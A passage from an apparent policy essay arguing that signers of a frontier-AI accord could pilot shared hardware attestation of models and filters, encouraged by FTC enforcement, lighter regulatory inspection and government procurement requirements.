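The accord's signers could try out a shared attestation without waiting for a law. NVIDIA makes protected GPUs, Google makes chips and runs a cloud, and most of the others train frontier models. They have already agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. But they have little commercial reason to try a shared attestation unless someone rewards the result. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises, which would give the signers some reason to keep evidence that they honored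 theirs.

Governments could offer a more direct reward. A regulator could announce that it will inspect companies with good attested records less often, and specify which attacks those records must withstand. Government departments could also require attestation when they buy AI services. They already need privacy for their own work, so they could ask for the model's hash and the filter's record in the same contract that provides it.
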